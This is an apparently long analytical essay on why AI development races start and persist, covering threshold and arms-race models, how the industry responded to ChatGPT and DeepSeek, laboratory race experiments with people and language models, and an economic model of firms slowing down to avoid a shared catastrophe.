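The average threshold in this example falls only from 2.7 to 2.5. Granovetter found an even more abrupt change in a crowd of 100 whose thresholds follow a bell curve around an average of 25. As the standard deviation increases to about 12.2, the final number of rioters rises slowly to about six. Just past that point, it jumps to nearly 100. The average attitude in a survey of developers would therefore be a poor predictor of how many end up racing.

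Developers may also care about some rivals more than others. If C still has a threshold of 3 but counts its closest competitor, B, twice, two racers are enough to bring it in when one of them is B. A false belief can have the same effect. Suppose C wrongly thinks a third developer is racing in secret. C enters, and D, E and F follow. By the time C discovers the mistake, it has five real rivals.

### Why the race does not unwind

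Suppose C's investor pulls out and C's threshold goes back to 3. C stays in the race because five others are now racing. All six developers keep racing, even though their thresholds are the same as when only two raced. Both outcomes are equilibria, and which one the developers are in depends on what happened earlier.

Getting C to leave would mean raising its threshold to 6, so that it would stay out even if everyone else raced. F would then see only four others racing and leave, followed by E and then D, and the race would shrink back to A and B. If F left for good instead, nobody would follow, because the other five would still see enough racers. F, the most reluctant developer, is probably the easiest to talk out of racing, but its departure would shrink the race the least.

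This assumes that entering and leaving the race cost nothing. In practice, a developer has even less reason to leave once it has paid for its data centres, just as the United States had less reason to abandon its atomic bomb project after investing in it.

Some cascades are easier to reverse than others. *Social Reinforcement* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2007) gives two examples with ten players. In the first, staying out is worth 0.5 and joining is worth the number of others who have joined. A single player who joins makes joining worthwhile for everyone, but nine would have to leave before the tenth wanted to. In the second, joining is worth the same as before, but staying out is worth 0.91 to the first player, 1.82 to the second, and so on up to 9.1 for the tenth. The tenth player can then start the cascade by joining and undo it by leaving.

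An actor may join a race without liking the result. Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, quotes a hockey player who thought it foolish to play without a helmet but did so because the others did. Schelling's players are all alike, and they can get stuck at the worse of two equilibria, each waiting for enough others to switch. He suggests carrying a weapon as another example, since a person may want to be armed only if everyone else is, and he asks whether the same is true of nations with nuclear weapons.

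### Imitation, information and common causes

Several companies can enter a market one after another simply by imitating each other, without any tipping. In tipping, an actor has a threshold and enters because the number of racers has changed what it stands to gain or lose. Granovetter avoided the word "contagion" because of this difference.

Companies may also learn from each other. If a respected rival spends billions on AI, an outsider may conclude that the rival knows something about future profits. Heal and Kunreuther distinguish this from cases where doing what others do is valuable in itself. When companies enter because they take a rival's spending as a sign of future profits, bad news about profits can lead them all to withdraw, whereas a company that entered for fear of its rivals has reason to stay as long as they do.

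Entrants may also all be reacting to the same event rather than to one another. In an example Granovetter borrows from the sociologist Max Weber, people on a street open their umbrellas at the same moment because it has started to rain. Granovetter considers the threshold model in effect falsified if most people's thresholds are 0% or 100%, because then hardly anyone's choice depends on anyone else's.

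These differences matter to anyone trying to slow a race. In the six-developer example, keeping C out keeps four developers out. If all six were responding to a fall in the price of chips, keeping C out would still leave five in the race.

### How a small doubt can spread

The six developers could see who was racing, but the two countries in *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) cannot. They decide at the same moment whether to build a new weapon, and each knows only its own cost of building. Both would almost certainly prefer that neither built, but both may build anyway because of what each suspects about the other.

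In an example that follows their rules, each country gets 0 if neither builds the weapon. A country without the weapon loses 20 if the other has it. A country that builds alone gains 0.1 minus its cost of building, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10. A country whose cost is below 0.1 will build regardless of what the other does, but the chance of facing such a country is only 1%.

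Let p be the chance that the other country builds. A country then does better to build if its cost is below

20p + 0.1(1 − p).

At p = 1%, this comes to about 0.3, so any country with a cost below 0.3 builds, which is 3% of possible countries. Each side can work this out about the other, so p rises to 3%. Building then makes sense at any cost below about 0.7, which raises p to 7%. The next steps raise it to 15%, 31%, 62% and 100%. Both sides can reason through all these steps before either has built anything. The only equilibrium is that both build, whatever their costs.

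Write F(c) for the chance that a country's cost is below c, and d for the loss from being caught without the weapon. Baliga and Sjöström prove that the fear spreads to everyone, however small the gain from building alone, if

F(c) × d ≥ c for every possible cost c.

Under this multiplier condition, a country at any cost level would build if it expected every country with a lower cost to build. A gap in the range of costs can stop the spread, as the missing rioter did. Suppose there is still a 1% chance that the other side always builds, but otherwise its cost is between 5 and 10. At p = 1%, only countries with costs below 0.3 want to build, so a country with a cost of 5 or more would not, and the spread stops.

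A smaller loss from being caught without the weapon would also help. If that loss were 5 instead of 20, the chance of building would level off at about 2%, because many countries would not build even against a rival that did. Openness by one side would help too. If everyone knew that one country's cost of building was above about 0.3, that country could hold back, and the other would build only in the 1% of cases where it would build whatever its rival did. For an AI race, this suggests that one government could calm both sides if it found a way to prove its own reluctance to race.

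### When talk can help

Baliga and Sjöström find an equilibrium in which talk works, even though a country that plans to build also wants the other to hold back and so has a reason to sound peaceful. Countries with very low costs of building ("very tough") and those with high costs ("normal") send a friendly message, while those in between ("fairly tough") send a hostile one. After two friendly messages, normal countries hold back and very tough ones build. After two hostile messages, neither country builds, and after one of each, both do.

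A fairly tough country mostly wants to do whatever its rival does. It sends a hostile message because, although this makes an arms race more likely, it removes any doubt about what the rival will do. A very tough country cares more about keeping its rival unarmed, so it sends a friendly message, as normal countries do. Once the fairly tough countries have identified themselves, the countries that sent friendly messages have a gap in their range of costs, and this gap stops the fear from spreading.

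With the numbers above, about 7% of countries are very tough, 11% fairly tough and 81% normal. About 68% of the time neither side builds, 21% of the time both do, and 12% of the time only one does. Without talk, both always build. If the gain from building alone falls to 0.01, so that only 0.1% of countries would always build, then about 88% of the time neither side builds. Talk therefore helps a great deal, but even a one in a thousand chance that a country would always build leaves at least one side building in about one case in eight.

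There are other equilibria, including one in which both sides ignore the messages. Talk also can't help in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side wants to build no matter what the other says. And friendly messages are hard to interpret. Baliga and Sjöström cite the 1935 naval agreement, which limited Germany's fleet to 35% of Britain's and which Hitler signed without meaning to keep.

### Doubt about a shared danger

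A related theory, called global games, deals with uncertainty about something that affects everyone, such as how bad an AI disaster would be. In the earlier worked example, each of the two rivals would race if its loss from a disaster were below 400 and hold back if it were above 760. Between those values, each would do what it expected the other to do.

Now suppose each rival has its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the cost. A rival whose estimate is 405 realises that the other's may be below 400, and the danger of being the only one to hold back is enough to make it race. That gives a rival at 410 a reason to race, and so on upwards. The same reasoning works downwards from 760, since a rival just below that figure expects the other to hold back and so holds back too.

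The two lines of reasoning meet at 580. A rival whose estimate is exactly 580 thinks the other's estimate is equally likely to be higher or lower, so it sees an even chance that the other will race. At those odds, holding back becomes the better choice at 580. Lecture slides from MIT use the same argument for two investors who each profit only if the other invests too.

In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, van Damme and Carlsson (1993) proved that in games with two players and two options, players must choose the risk-dominant option as the errors shrink towards zero. Two rivals who are both nearly certain that the loss from disaster is 570 would therefore race, although both would be far better off if they both held back.

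The result partly carries over to larger groups. In *Global Games*, Morris and Shin (2000) describe a simple rule for groups of similar players with two options. Under this rule, each of six developers at the meeting point would treat every number of racing rivals, from none to five, as equally likely. But in more general games, the outcome may depend on fine details of the errors, according to *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*.

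In Baliga and Sjöström's model, two countries can end up in an arms race even when restraint is risk dominant. If the loss from being caught without the weapon is 12 and each country's cost of building it is 8, holding back is the better choice for a country that thinks its rival is equally likely to build or hold back. Both build anyway, because neither can rule out that the other's cost is low. Either large doubts about a rival's private motives or tiny doubts about a shared danger can therefore start a race.

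### When entry attracts and when it repels

All these chains occur only if each entry makes entering more attractive to others, compared with staying out. Heal and Kunreuther call this property increasing differences. If each entry makes entering less attractive, newcomers divide the prize until the next one would lose money, and the race stops growing.

Both forces can operate in the same race. Suppose that racers split a prize of 100 equally and each pays 58 to take part. An actor that stays out loses 10 for every racer, perhaps because it becomes dependent on them, while a racer avoids that loss. With n others already racing, entering instead of staying out is worth

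100/(n + 1) + 10n − 58.

| Others already racing | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of entering | 42 | 2 | −5 | −3 | 2 | 9 |

Two of six actors enter, and a third stays out because its share of the prize would be too small. But if something pushes two more in, the fifth and sixth follow, because staying out would now leave them worse off than racing. When all six race, each ends up about 41 worse off than if nobody had raced, but none leaves because leaving would mean a loss of 50. Granovetter's simple model doesn't cover this case, since it assumes the value of joining changes sign only once as more actors join.

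Several features of AI make entry attract more entry:

- A state or company may fear domination by those that race, as in the last section's entry condition.
- Early entrants lower the costs of later ones, which can copy their work and hire their engineers. Heal and Kunreuther give the example of unleaded petrol, which other countries could adopt more cheaply after the United States had paid for the new engines and refineries.
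- A company that releases a risky product attracts less blame if its competitors have already done so.

Other features of a race make one racer's entry discourage others. Customers, chips and skilled researchers are limited, so each new company makes them harder for the next to get. Price cuts also reduce the profits available. In May 2024, after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a cheap model, Alibaba cut some of its prices by up to 97% and Baidu made two models free. The risk of a shared disaster can also discourage entry, if each extra racer adds enough danger to make the game resemble chicken.

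In *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström (2019) find that one state's aggression encourages aggression by another when conflict does little harm and moving first brings a large advantage, and discourages it otherwise. By that rule, AI competition between states should turn into a race most easily if they believe that the first to reach superintelligence wins everything and that racing is not very dangerous.

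### The response to ChatGPT

Researchers can test a threshold model properly when many similar groups face the same choice. In a family planning study that Granovetter describes, David Dozier estimated women's thresholds in 18 Korean villages and used them to predict what would happen in five others. The predictions beat standard methods once the estimates explained more than half of the variation in thresholds. There is only one AI industry, so the evidence has to come from who entered, when, and what they said about it.

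OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In January 2023, Microsoft announced a further multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI. Google announced Bard on 6 February, a day before Microsoft presented a chatbot for its Bing search engine. Baidu, the Chinese search company, confirmed its own chatbot on 7 February. Meta released its first Llama model later that month, Anthropic released Claude in March, and Alibaba and Amazon announced models in April. Companies founded that year included Elon Musk's xAI, Mistral in France, and Moonshot, 01.AI and DeepSeek in China.

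After ChatGPT's release, rival companies seem to have responded mostly to ChatGPT itself and not to each other. It gained users faster than almost any earlier product, and every company could see at once that people wanted chatbots. Google, Baidu and Meta had worked on language models for years, so they could respond within weeks, which left little time to react to each other.

Some statements do suggest thresholds. In December 2022, Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff that Google had to be more cautious than a start-up because it had more "reputational risk". Two months later it announced Bard anyway. Google already knew that such systems were possible, so the change was in the demand for them and the threat to its search business. In March 2023, Anthropic said that it had trained the first version of Claude a year earlier but held it back from the public, and that it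 was now releasing Claude because the gap between it and public systems had narrowed. That is close to a stated threshold, though for releasing a model rather than building one.

Musk's case is more ambiguous. He registered xAI in March 2023 and later that month signed the letter calling for a six-month pause on the most powerful systems. In July he said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but a pause didn't seem realistic, so xAI would build it. An entrant that would race only if enough others did might say this, but so might one that wanted the prize and preferred to blame its rivals.

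The evidence is better for a later link in the chain, from Meta to 01.AI. 01.AI based its first model, released in November 2023, on the design of Meta's Llama. Meta's entry made 01.AI's cheaper, which is how one entry is supposed to encourage another. But 01.AI might have entered without Llama, at a higher cost.

Spending rose some time after the product announcements. Alphabet, Google's parent company, put about $32 billion into data centres and other capital projects in both 2022 and 2023, then $52.5 billion in 2024. Meta's capital spending fell from $32 billion in 2022 to $28 billion in 2023, then rose to $39 billion in 2024. A chip shortage explains some of the delay. Growing demand from customers accounts for part of the later rise, and fear of falling behind probably contributed too. In July 2024 Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the risk of investing too little was "dramatically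 greater" than that of investing too much.

### The response to DeepSeek

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a freely downloadable model that came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model. The company had said that the final training run for the underlying model cost about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research. A week later, the chip maker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day. Many investors evidently expected cheap competition to reduce spending on AI.

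American spending kept rising after R1's release, but the increases mostly continued a trend, so they are weak evidence of tipping. Microsoft had announced an $80 billion plan on 3 January 2025, before R1 came out. OpenAI and its partners presented Stargate, a data centre project worth up to $500 billion, the day after R1's release, and they must have negotiated it earlier. Alphabet announced plans on 4 February to spend $75 billion that year, and Amazon said two days later that it would spend about $100 billion.

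DeepSeek had a clearer effect on how quickly its rivals released models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed the new competitor on 27 January and said OpenAI would "pull up some releases". Alibaba released a new model on 29 January, the first day of the Lunar New Year, and in February it promised 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years for computing and AI. Baidu, which had long defended keeping its models closed, said it would make its next one open. All of these companies were already in the race, so DeepSeek changed their speed and strategy rather than bringing them in.

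DeepSeek's freely available models gave some weaker companies a reason to stop racing. Tencent had its own models but also offered DeepSeek's to its users, since that gave it a strong model it didn't have to build. An earlier freely available model had made it cheaper for 01.AI to enter the race, but DeepSeek's made it less worthwhile to stay. 01.AI gave up training very large models around the time of R1's release and went on to sell services built on DeepSeek's models.

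## What people and language models do in race experiments

Researchers can run a small artificial race many times with different players, whereas they can't rerun 2022 without ChatGPT to see which rivals would have entered anyway. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han ran such an experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, using a simplified version of a race model that Han and others published in 2020.

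### A race for two pounds

Each participant played a company competing online with one other company, run by a stranger. In every round, both chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Neither saw the other's choice until both had decided. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after the fifth and each later round it ended with a chance of 0.2, which makes nine rounds on average. A player earned these points in each round:

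| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player plays Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player plays Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Whoever had gone furthest at the end won another 100 points, and tied players got 50 each. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a 60% maximum, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 40% chance of losing everything. The loser always kept the points from each round.

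The 100-point prize was worth £2. Participants received £2 for taking part and a bonus of at most £5. Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished, and the main regressions use 2,888 choices by 338 people.

### More danger, same choices

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two hypotheses before collecting data, and the results supported neither. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but people played Unsafe about 56% of the time at both levels. They also expected people's general attitude to risk, measured by which of six gambles each person picked, to predict who played Unsafe, but it did not.

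The first of these failures is surprising because the incentives were so different. The next table shows the expected points for players who make the same choice in every round, with T, R, P and S as before. "Trust needed" is how sure a player must be that the rival will always play Safe before always playing Safe too.

| Maximum risk | T | R | P | S | Game | Trust needed | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
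| 10% | 109 | 59 | 61 | 5 | Deadlock | None is enough | 64% |
| 60% | 49 | 59 | 27 | 5 | Stag hunt | 68% | 56% |
| 90% | 12 | 59 | 7 | 5 | Stag hunt | 3% | 56% |

Real players could switch between Safe and Unsafe, so these figures simplify their choice. Even so, raising the maximum from 60% to 90% makes always playing Unsafe a very bad bet, but people hardly reacted. They may have found the odds hard to work out, or cared more about beating the other player than about a pound or two.

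People played Unsafe more often when the maximum was only 10%. But Fernández Domingos and Han added that group after seeing the first results, and it had a very different mix of people, with South Africans making up 69% of it, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The difference is no longer statistically significant once the regressions control for nationality, other personal details and what happened earlier in the race.

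### Following a rival

Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns after these null results, so a new experiment is needed to confirm what they found. The clearest pattern is that people tended to play Unsafe after their rival had done so. For a player who had just played Safe and was about level in the race, a rival's Unsafe move multiplied the odds of playing Unsafe by about 1.8 (a coefficient of about 0.6). A player who would otherwise have played Unsafe half the time would do so about 65% of the time.

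The rival's choice seems to have mattered more to players who had just played Unsafe themselves, though the evidence for this difference is weak. For these players, the coefficient on the rival's choice is about 1.0, which would raise a 50% chance of playing Unsafe to 73%. People who played Unsafe in the first round also tended to do so later.

This may not all be a response to the rival. A player who likes Unsafe may provoke the rival into playing it and then carry on as before, which would look like copying. The regression that Fernández Domingos and Han planned in advance allows for some pairs playing Unsafe more than others throughout, and it gives a lower coefficient of 0.28, which narrowly misses statistical significance. That estimate may be too low, because if two players copy each other until both always play Unsafe, the regression can count their copying as a fixed habit of the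 pair. Pairing players with a computer whose choices are set in advance would show how much they respond to a rival.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Adding up the coefficients in the fullest regression shows how a lead of one step changed the odds of playing Unsafe, depending on the previous round:

| Previous round | Odds of playing Unsafe with a one-step lead |
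|---|---|
| Both played Safe | 0.74 times as high |
| Only the rival played Unsafe | 0.92 times as high |
| Only the player played Unsafe | 1.19 times as high |
| Both played Unsafe | 1.23 times as high |

Only the first row has its own significance test, and the result is barely significant (p = 0.048). It is not significant if the regression leaves out the player's first choice (p = 0.11). The simpler regressions estimate one average effect for all four cases, and in those, being ahead goes with slightly more Unsafe play, if anything.

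One reason is that people get ahead by playing Unsafe, so the leaders include many who like to play it. This could hide a real tendency to relax when ahead. An experimenter could separate the two effects by giving randomly chosen players a head start.

### Four strategies

Fernández Domingos and Han also asked which strategies would spread if players copied whoever did well. Their evolutionary model has four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that copy the rival's last choice, one opening with Safe and the other with Unsafe. In a simulated population of 100, a player compares its score with another player's and may adopt that player's strategy. Occasionally a player switches strategy at random.

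When players nearly always adopt the more successful strategy, always playing Unsafe wins out at a maximum risk of 10%. At 60%, the most common strategy is to start with Unsafe and then copy the rival, and at 90% it is to start with Safe and then copy the rival. Always playing Safe never does well, because a rival can play Unsafe once, stay half a step ahead and take the whole prize. In a nine-round race with a 90% maximum risk, playing Unsafe once adds only a 10% chance of losing everything.

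The result at 90% occurs because a player can do better by deliberately losing the race. A player who opens with Safe and then copies an always-Unsafe rival stays half a step behind and loses. Over nine rounds, it is certain to keep 16.6 points, while the winner will probably lose everything and has an expected score of only 11.8. A state that feared a rival's superintelligence would be unlikely to prefer second place.

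The strongly competitive version of the model predicts almost constant Unsafe play at the two lower risks and almost none at 90%, but people behaved very differently. In the version that fits best, copying is close to random: when one strategy earns 50 points more than another, players copy the better one only 62% of the time. This version reproduces the small differences between the groups, but because copying is so random, the fit is weak evidence for the four strategies. None of the strategies accounts for who is ahead, so the model can't show that falling behind makes people reckless.

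### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), including Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven language models play the two-player race, each against a copy of itself. Most of the seven are small, cheap models rather than their makers' strongest. The table shows the share of Unsafe choices in the first five rounds and the information that best predicted a player's later choices.

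| Player | Unsafe | Best predictor |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Lead |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's last choice |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Maximum risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | None stands out |
| People | 56% | Rival's last choice |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | Maximum risk |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 73–83% | Rival's last choice |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | Maximum risk |

GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average but didn't behave much like people, since the rival's last choice hardly helped to predict what it did. Claude Opus 5 responded to danger much more sharply than people did, playing Unsafe almost always when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. Gemini-3-Flash's rate of Unsafe play also fell, from 100% at the lowest risk to 54% at the highest, while GPT-5-nano's stayed between 12% and 15% at every level.

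People's play varied far more than any one model's. Pham and colleagues sorted 760 records of play into eleven common patterns, leaving some unclassified. People produced all eleven. Claude Opus 5 produced only two, both of which begin with two Safe choices, and 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three mostly Safe patterns. But 340 different people ought to vary more than one model playing 60 times from the same instructions, so one person playing 60 times would be a closer comparison.

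Pham and colleagues told models how willing their company's executive was to take risks. Unsafe play was 50 to 98 percentage points higher with the boldest description than with the most cautious one. People's own attitudes to risk barely predicted how they played. If a company let AI agents make such decisions, its instructions to them might therefore matter more than its choice of model.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. In a separate test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model outside the seven, recalled the rules 97% of the time but worked out the state of the race after a move only 22% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time. Pham and colleagues report no such test for the other models. They also found that retelling the same game as a different story could raise Qwen's share of Unsafe choices from zero to about a third. The labels "Safe" and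 "Unsafe" may themselves influence a model trained to be safe.

Only the two OpenAI models played in larger groups:

| Model | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

Neither model became steadily more reckless as the group grew, but this is a poor test of whether crowded races are more dangerous, because the payoffs changed along with the number of players. In each round, two players who both choose Safe earn 1 point each, while five who all choose Safe lose 0.2 points each.

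When the instructions said nothing about the executive, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe more often from last place (33%) than from first (20%). Under the boldest descriptions of the executive, it played Unsafe more often from first place (63%) than from last (50%). Pham and colleagues suspect the same problem as with people, which is that the models that get ahead are the ones that play Unsafe most.

### Experiments on patent races

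Older experiments measured how hard people try rather than how much danger they accept. In 2002, David Zizzo published a test of Harris and Vickers's model of a patent race that involves luck. Contrary to their predictions, leaders invested no more than followers who were not far behind, and followers did not give up as the gap grew. Tied players invested more near the finish, as the theory predicts, but so did players in general.

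A newer experiment produced results closer to theory. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, had people choose no, low or high effort in each round, with higher effort costing more. If both players made some effort, each also gained an extra step from the other's work. In theory, a follower two or more steps behind should quit. In the experiment, tied players tried hardest, leaders came next and followers tried least. These results may differ from the earlier ones because luck played no part in this race, so a follower had less reason to hope to catch up. Each person also played ten races, and behaviour moved closer to the theory in the second half of the sessions.

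Neither result contradicts the idea that laggards gamble. Effort cost money in these races, so a player who expected to lose could save money by giving up. In the Safe-or-Unsafe race, going faster earned points immediately, and players faced the danger only if they won. A company that has fallen behind might both spend less on research and release what it already has with fewer tests.

Kassab and Xie also describe a 2005 experiment by Silipo in which players could choose to do their research together. Evenly matched players were more likely to cooperate at the start than unevenly matched ones, but they stopped cooperating as they neared the finish. An agreement between AI developers might break down in the same way if they all believed superintelligence was close.

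### Races with room to negotiate

Unlike in the Safe-or-Unsafe race, where participants couldn't talk to each other, talking is central to *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game about the future of AI. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) says the game typically has four teams, which play governments such as China and the United States and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. A game takes four to five hours. Its creators made an online version but found in-person games more instructive.

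The people who ran 43 of these games between 2020 and 2024 reported that races tended to destabilise the game's world. Teams often reached international agreements, which then came under strain, and cybersecurity and unexpected crises could change the course of play. These games are useful for finding moves that a two-choice game leaves out, such as stealing a rival's model or bargaining over a treaty. Researchers can then build those moves into a model or a controlled experiment.

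The role-playing game can't show how likely any of its outcomes is. The organisers wrote rules in which powerful AI is achievable, decided what followed from the players' moves, and judged the lessons afterwards. No comparison group played without a race. Someone playing a president for an afternoon has no voters or generals to answer to, and may take risks just to see what happens.

### Private ruin and shared disaster

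The finding about rivals is the most likely to apply outside the laboratory. In many experiments with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, people also copy what the other player did last, and their attitudes to risk predict little. A board of directors or a government may not behave like an anonymous player with £2 at stake, because they have advisers, reputations and months to think, though they also have more reason to fear a rival's next move.

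The findings about danger are much harder to apply. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, stresses that an AI lab bears only part of the danger that its speed adds, but in the experiment a player's Unsafe choices endangered nobody else. Ruin was also hardly worse than defeat, since a ruined winner got nothing and a player who always chose Safe and lost could expect about 5 points. People who were losing therefore had little reason to be careful. Some experiments on treaties use a disaster that hits the whole group, but their players aren't racing for a prize.

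A shared disaster could change how much trust a player needs to always play Safe. Suppose that, at the 60% maximum, a setback for either winner wiped out both players. The trust needed would fall from 68% to 46% if tied players' setbacks were independent, but would rise slightly, to 71%, if they always happened together. If each player also lost a further 100 points in the disaster, then with independent setbacks Safe would be the better choice whatever the rival did, and with simultaneous ones the trust needed would be only 26%. People might therefore be more careful about a shared disaster, but this would need to be tested, because the participants hardly changed their behaviour when the trust needed fell from 68% to 3%.

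## When rivals slow down without an agreement

If a disaster would ruin every competitor, each has a selfish reason to avoid it, and that might slow a race without a treaty or law. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh work out when this would happen with two AI firms that care only about their own profits.

### A speed that keeps both firms safe

At every moment, each firm sees how capable the other is and chooses how fast to advance, from 0 to 1. The safety level, which represents progress in safety research and the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g. The firms can't change g, which is below their top speed. There is no danger while the leader's capability is at or below the safety level. Once it is higher, a disaster can strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. A pause doesn't end the danger immediately, because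 existing systems remain dangerous until safety catches up. The follower's capability doesn't affect the danger.

Until a disaster happens, a firm earns profit at the rate

e^(aA − bB),

where A is its own capability, B is its rival's, and a is larger than b. Each firm gains from its own progress and loses from its rival's, but both earn more if they advance together. Development costs nothing, so the danger is the only reason to go slowly.

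As an example, we measure capability in years of full-speed work and set a = 0.3 and b = 0.1. A year of progress then raises a firm's profit by about 35%, and a year of progress by its rival lowers it by about 10%. The firms discount the future at a rate of r = 0.25 a year, and safety advances at half their top speed (g = 0.5). When the leader's capability is above the safety level, disaster strikes at a rate of h per year, regardless of the size of the gap. At h = 0.1, the chance of disaster in a year is 9.5%.

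Suppose the firms are level with each other and with safety. If both race forever, profits grow at 0.2 a year while discounting and danger shrink their expected value at 0.25 + h, so racing is worth 1/(0.05 + h) times a firm's current yearly profit. If both pace, meaning that they advance at speed g and stay level with safety, profits grow at only 0.1 a year but there is no danger. Pacing forever is therefore worth 1/(0.25 − 0.1), or about 6.7, times current yearly profit. Racing and pacing are worth the same when h = 0.1.

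Even if these firms could decide together, they would race unless the chance of disaster was above 9.5% a year. Ten years of racing at that rate has a 63% chance of ending in disaster. The firms accept this risk because they count only their own lost profits. A firm that also cared about other people's losses would want to slow down at a lower level of risk.

### The leader waits while the follower races

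The two economists compare a racing strategy, which is full speed in every situation, with a pacing strategy, which depends on where the firms are:

- Firms that are level with each other race up to the safety level and then pace along it.
- If they are level but already above safety, they pause until it catches up, unless it is too far behind, in which case they race.
- A follower always races.
- A leader either races or holds back until the follower has caught up, whichever pays better.

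Restraint involves a follower racing at full speed, because the follower adds no danger while it is behind and earns more by progressing. It also has to catch up before the two can pace together, so if it slowed down, the leader would have less reason to wait.

The leader gives up more by pacing, and a large lead can make racing the better choice. Suppose h = 0.12 and the leader is exactly at the safety level, half a year ahead of its rival. If it paces, the follower catches up after a year, and then both pace. That is worth 6.4 to the leader, compared with 5.9 if it races on. At the same h, a leader more than about 1.6 years ahead does better by racing forever. If it paced, the follower would need over three years to catch up, and the follower's progress would reduce the leader's profits all that time.

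Firms that have already passed the safety level may be unwilling to wait for safety to catch up. At h = 0.12, two evenly matched firms pause only if that will happen within about seven months. At h = 0.2, they will wait up to two years. In a longer pause, they would lose too much growth and still be in danger for most of it, so firms that don't pause early enough may never pause.

### Three levels of danger

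The main theorem covers equilibria in which a firm's choice depends only on current capabilities and the safety level. When the danger above the safety level is constant, the pacing strategy is an equilibrium if h is at least (1 − g)(a − b), and the racing strategy is an equilibrium if h is at most (1 − g)a. In the example, these cut-offs are 0.10 and 0.15.

| h | Chance of disaster in a year of racing | Worth of racing together | Worth of pacing together | Equilibrium |
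|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 10.0 | 6.7 | Racing only |
| 0.12 | 11% | 5.9 | 6.7 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.20 | 18% | 4.0 | 6.7 | Pacing only |

At h = 0.1, both firms start to prefer pacing together and pacing becomes possible, but racing remains an equilibrium up to h = 0.15.

Pacing fails below 0.1 because either firm can break away. A firm that races from a level start is always at the frontier, so it faces the same danger as in a joint race, and it earns at least as much because its rival may be slower. Neither firm will therefore accept an arrangement in which it earns less than in a joint race.

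When h is between 0.1 and 0.15, a firm can't get the benefits of joint pacing by slowing down alone. If the firms start level and the rival keeps racing, the danger depends on the rival's capability, so the slower firm loses profit without reducing the danger. A lead helps a little, because the leader can pace safely until its rival draws level. In the example, where h = 0.12 and the lead is half a year, this takes a year. Slowing down is worth 6.4 to the leader if the rival then paces too, but 5.7 if the rival keeps racing. Racing throughout is worth 5.9, so the leader's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do, as in a stag hunt.

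Above 0.15, a leader at the safety level gains by slowing down even if its rival never will, because a period without danger is worth more than the lead it loses. A plan to race in every situation is then not subgame perfect, since a firm that got ahead would not want to follow it. If the firms start level, slowing down would still gain nothing against a rival that really did race forever, but a threat to race forever is no longer believable.

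The model assumes that both firms know the danger, h. If one firm put h at 0.08, it would value racing at 7.7 and stop pacing, even if its rival correctly put h at 0.2. Whether pacing can last therefore depends on the less worried firm. The middle range in the example runs from about a 9.5% to a 14% chance of disaster a year, and nobody can estimate the real danger that precisely.

Firms can also respond to what happened earlier, as Rose does when she stops handing over caps after Bill keeps his. Suppose both firms pace until one stops, and then both race forever. If h is low enough to make that threat believable, pacing can last exactly when each firm prefers it to racing at every later date. This result holds for many other profit formulas.

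Such cooperation doesn't always make anyone safer. If h is in the middle range and a is larger than r + h, there is an equilibrium in which the firms take turns racing, and both earn more than they would by pacing. The first firm to race goes above the safety level immediately.

### Faster safety, patience and hidden progress

Faster progress in safety makes pacing easier to sustain, because the firms give up less speed to stay level with it. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.7 in the example, the cut-offs fall to 0.06 and 0.09, so racing is no longer an equilibrium at h = 0.12. But if the danger rises in proportion to the leader's distance above the safety level, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can. Racing firms would rise above the safety level only slowly, so the danger would stay low for a long time.

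Patience does not affect the cut-offs when the danger is constant. When the danger grows with distance, patient firms are more willing to pace because they give more weight to the later, more dangerous years of a race.

So far, each firm has seen its rival's progress immediately. In practice, AI companies work with new models internally before releasing them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* includes a version in which a model becomes visible, profitable and dangerous only when its developer deploys it, after a fixed lag. A firm can then race in secret for the length of the lag and build up a lead before its rival responds. The rival can race too once it finds out, but it can't undo the lead. In the example, pacing can last only if the lag is no longer than this:

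| h | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| 0.101 | 1.6 months |
| 0.105 | 8 months |
| 0.12 | 3.2 years |
| 0.15 or more | Any lag |

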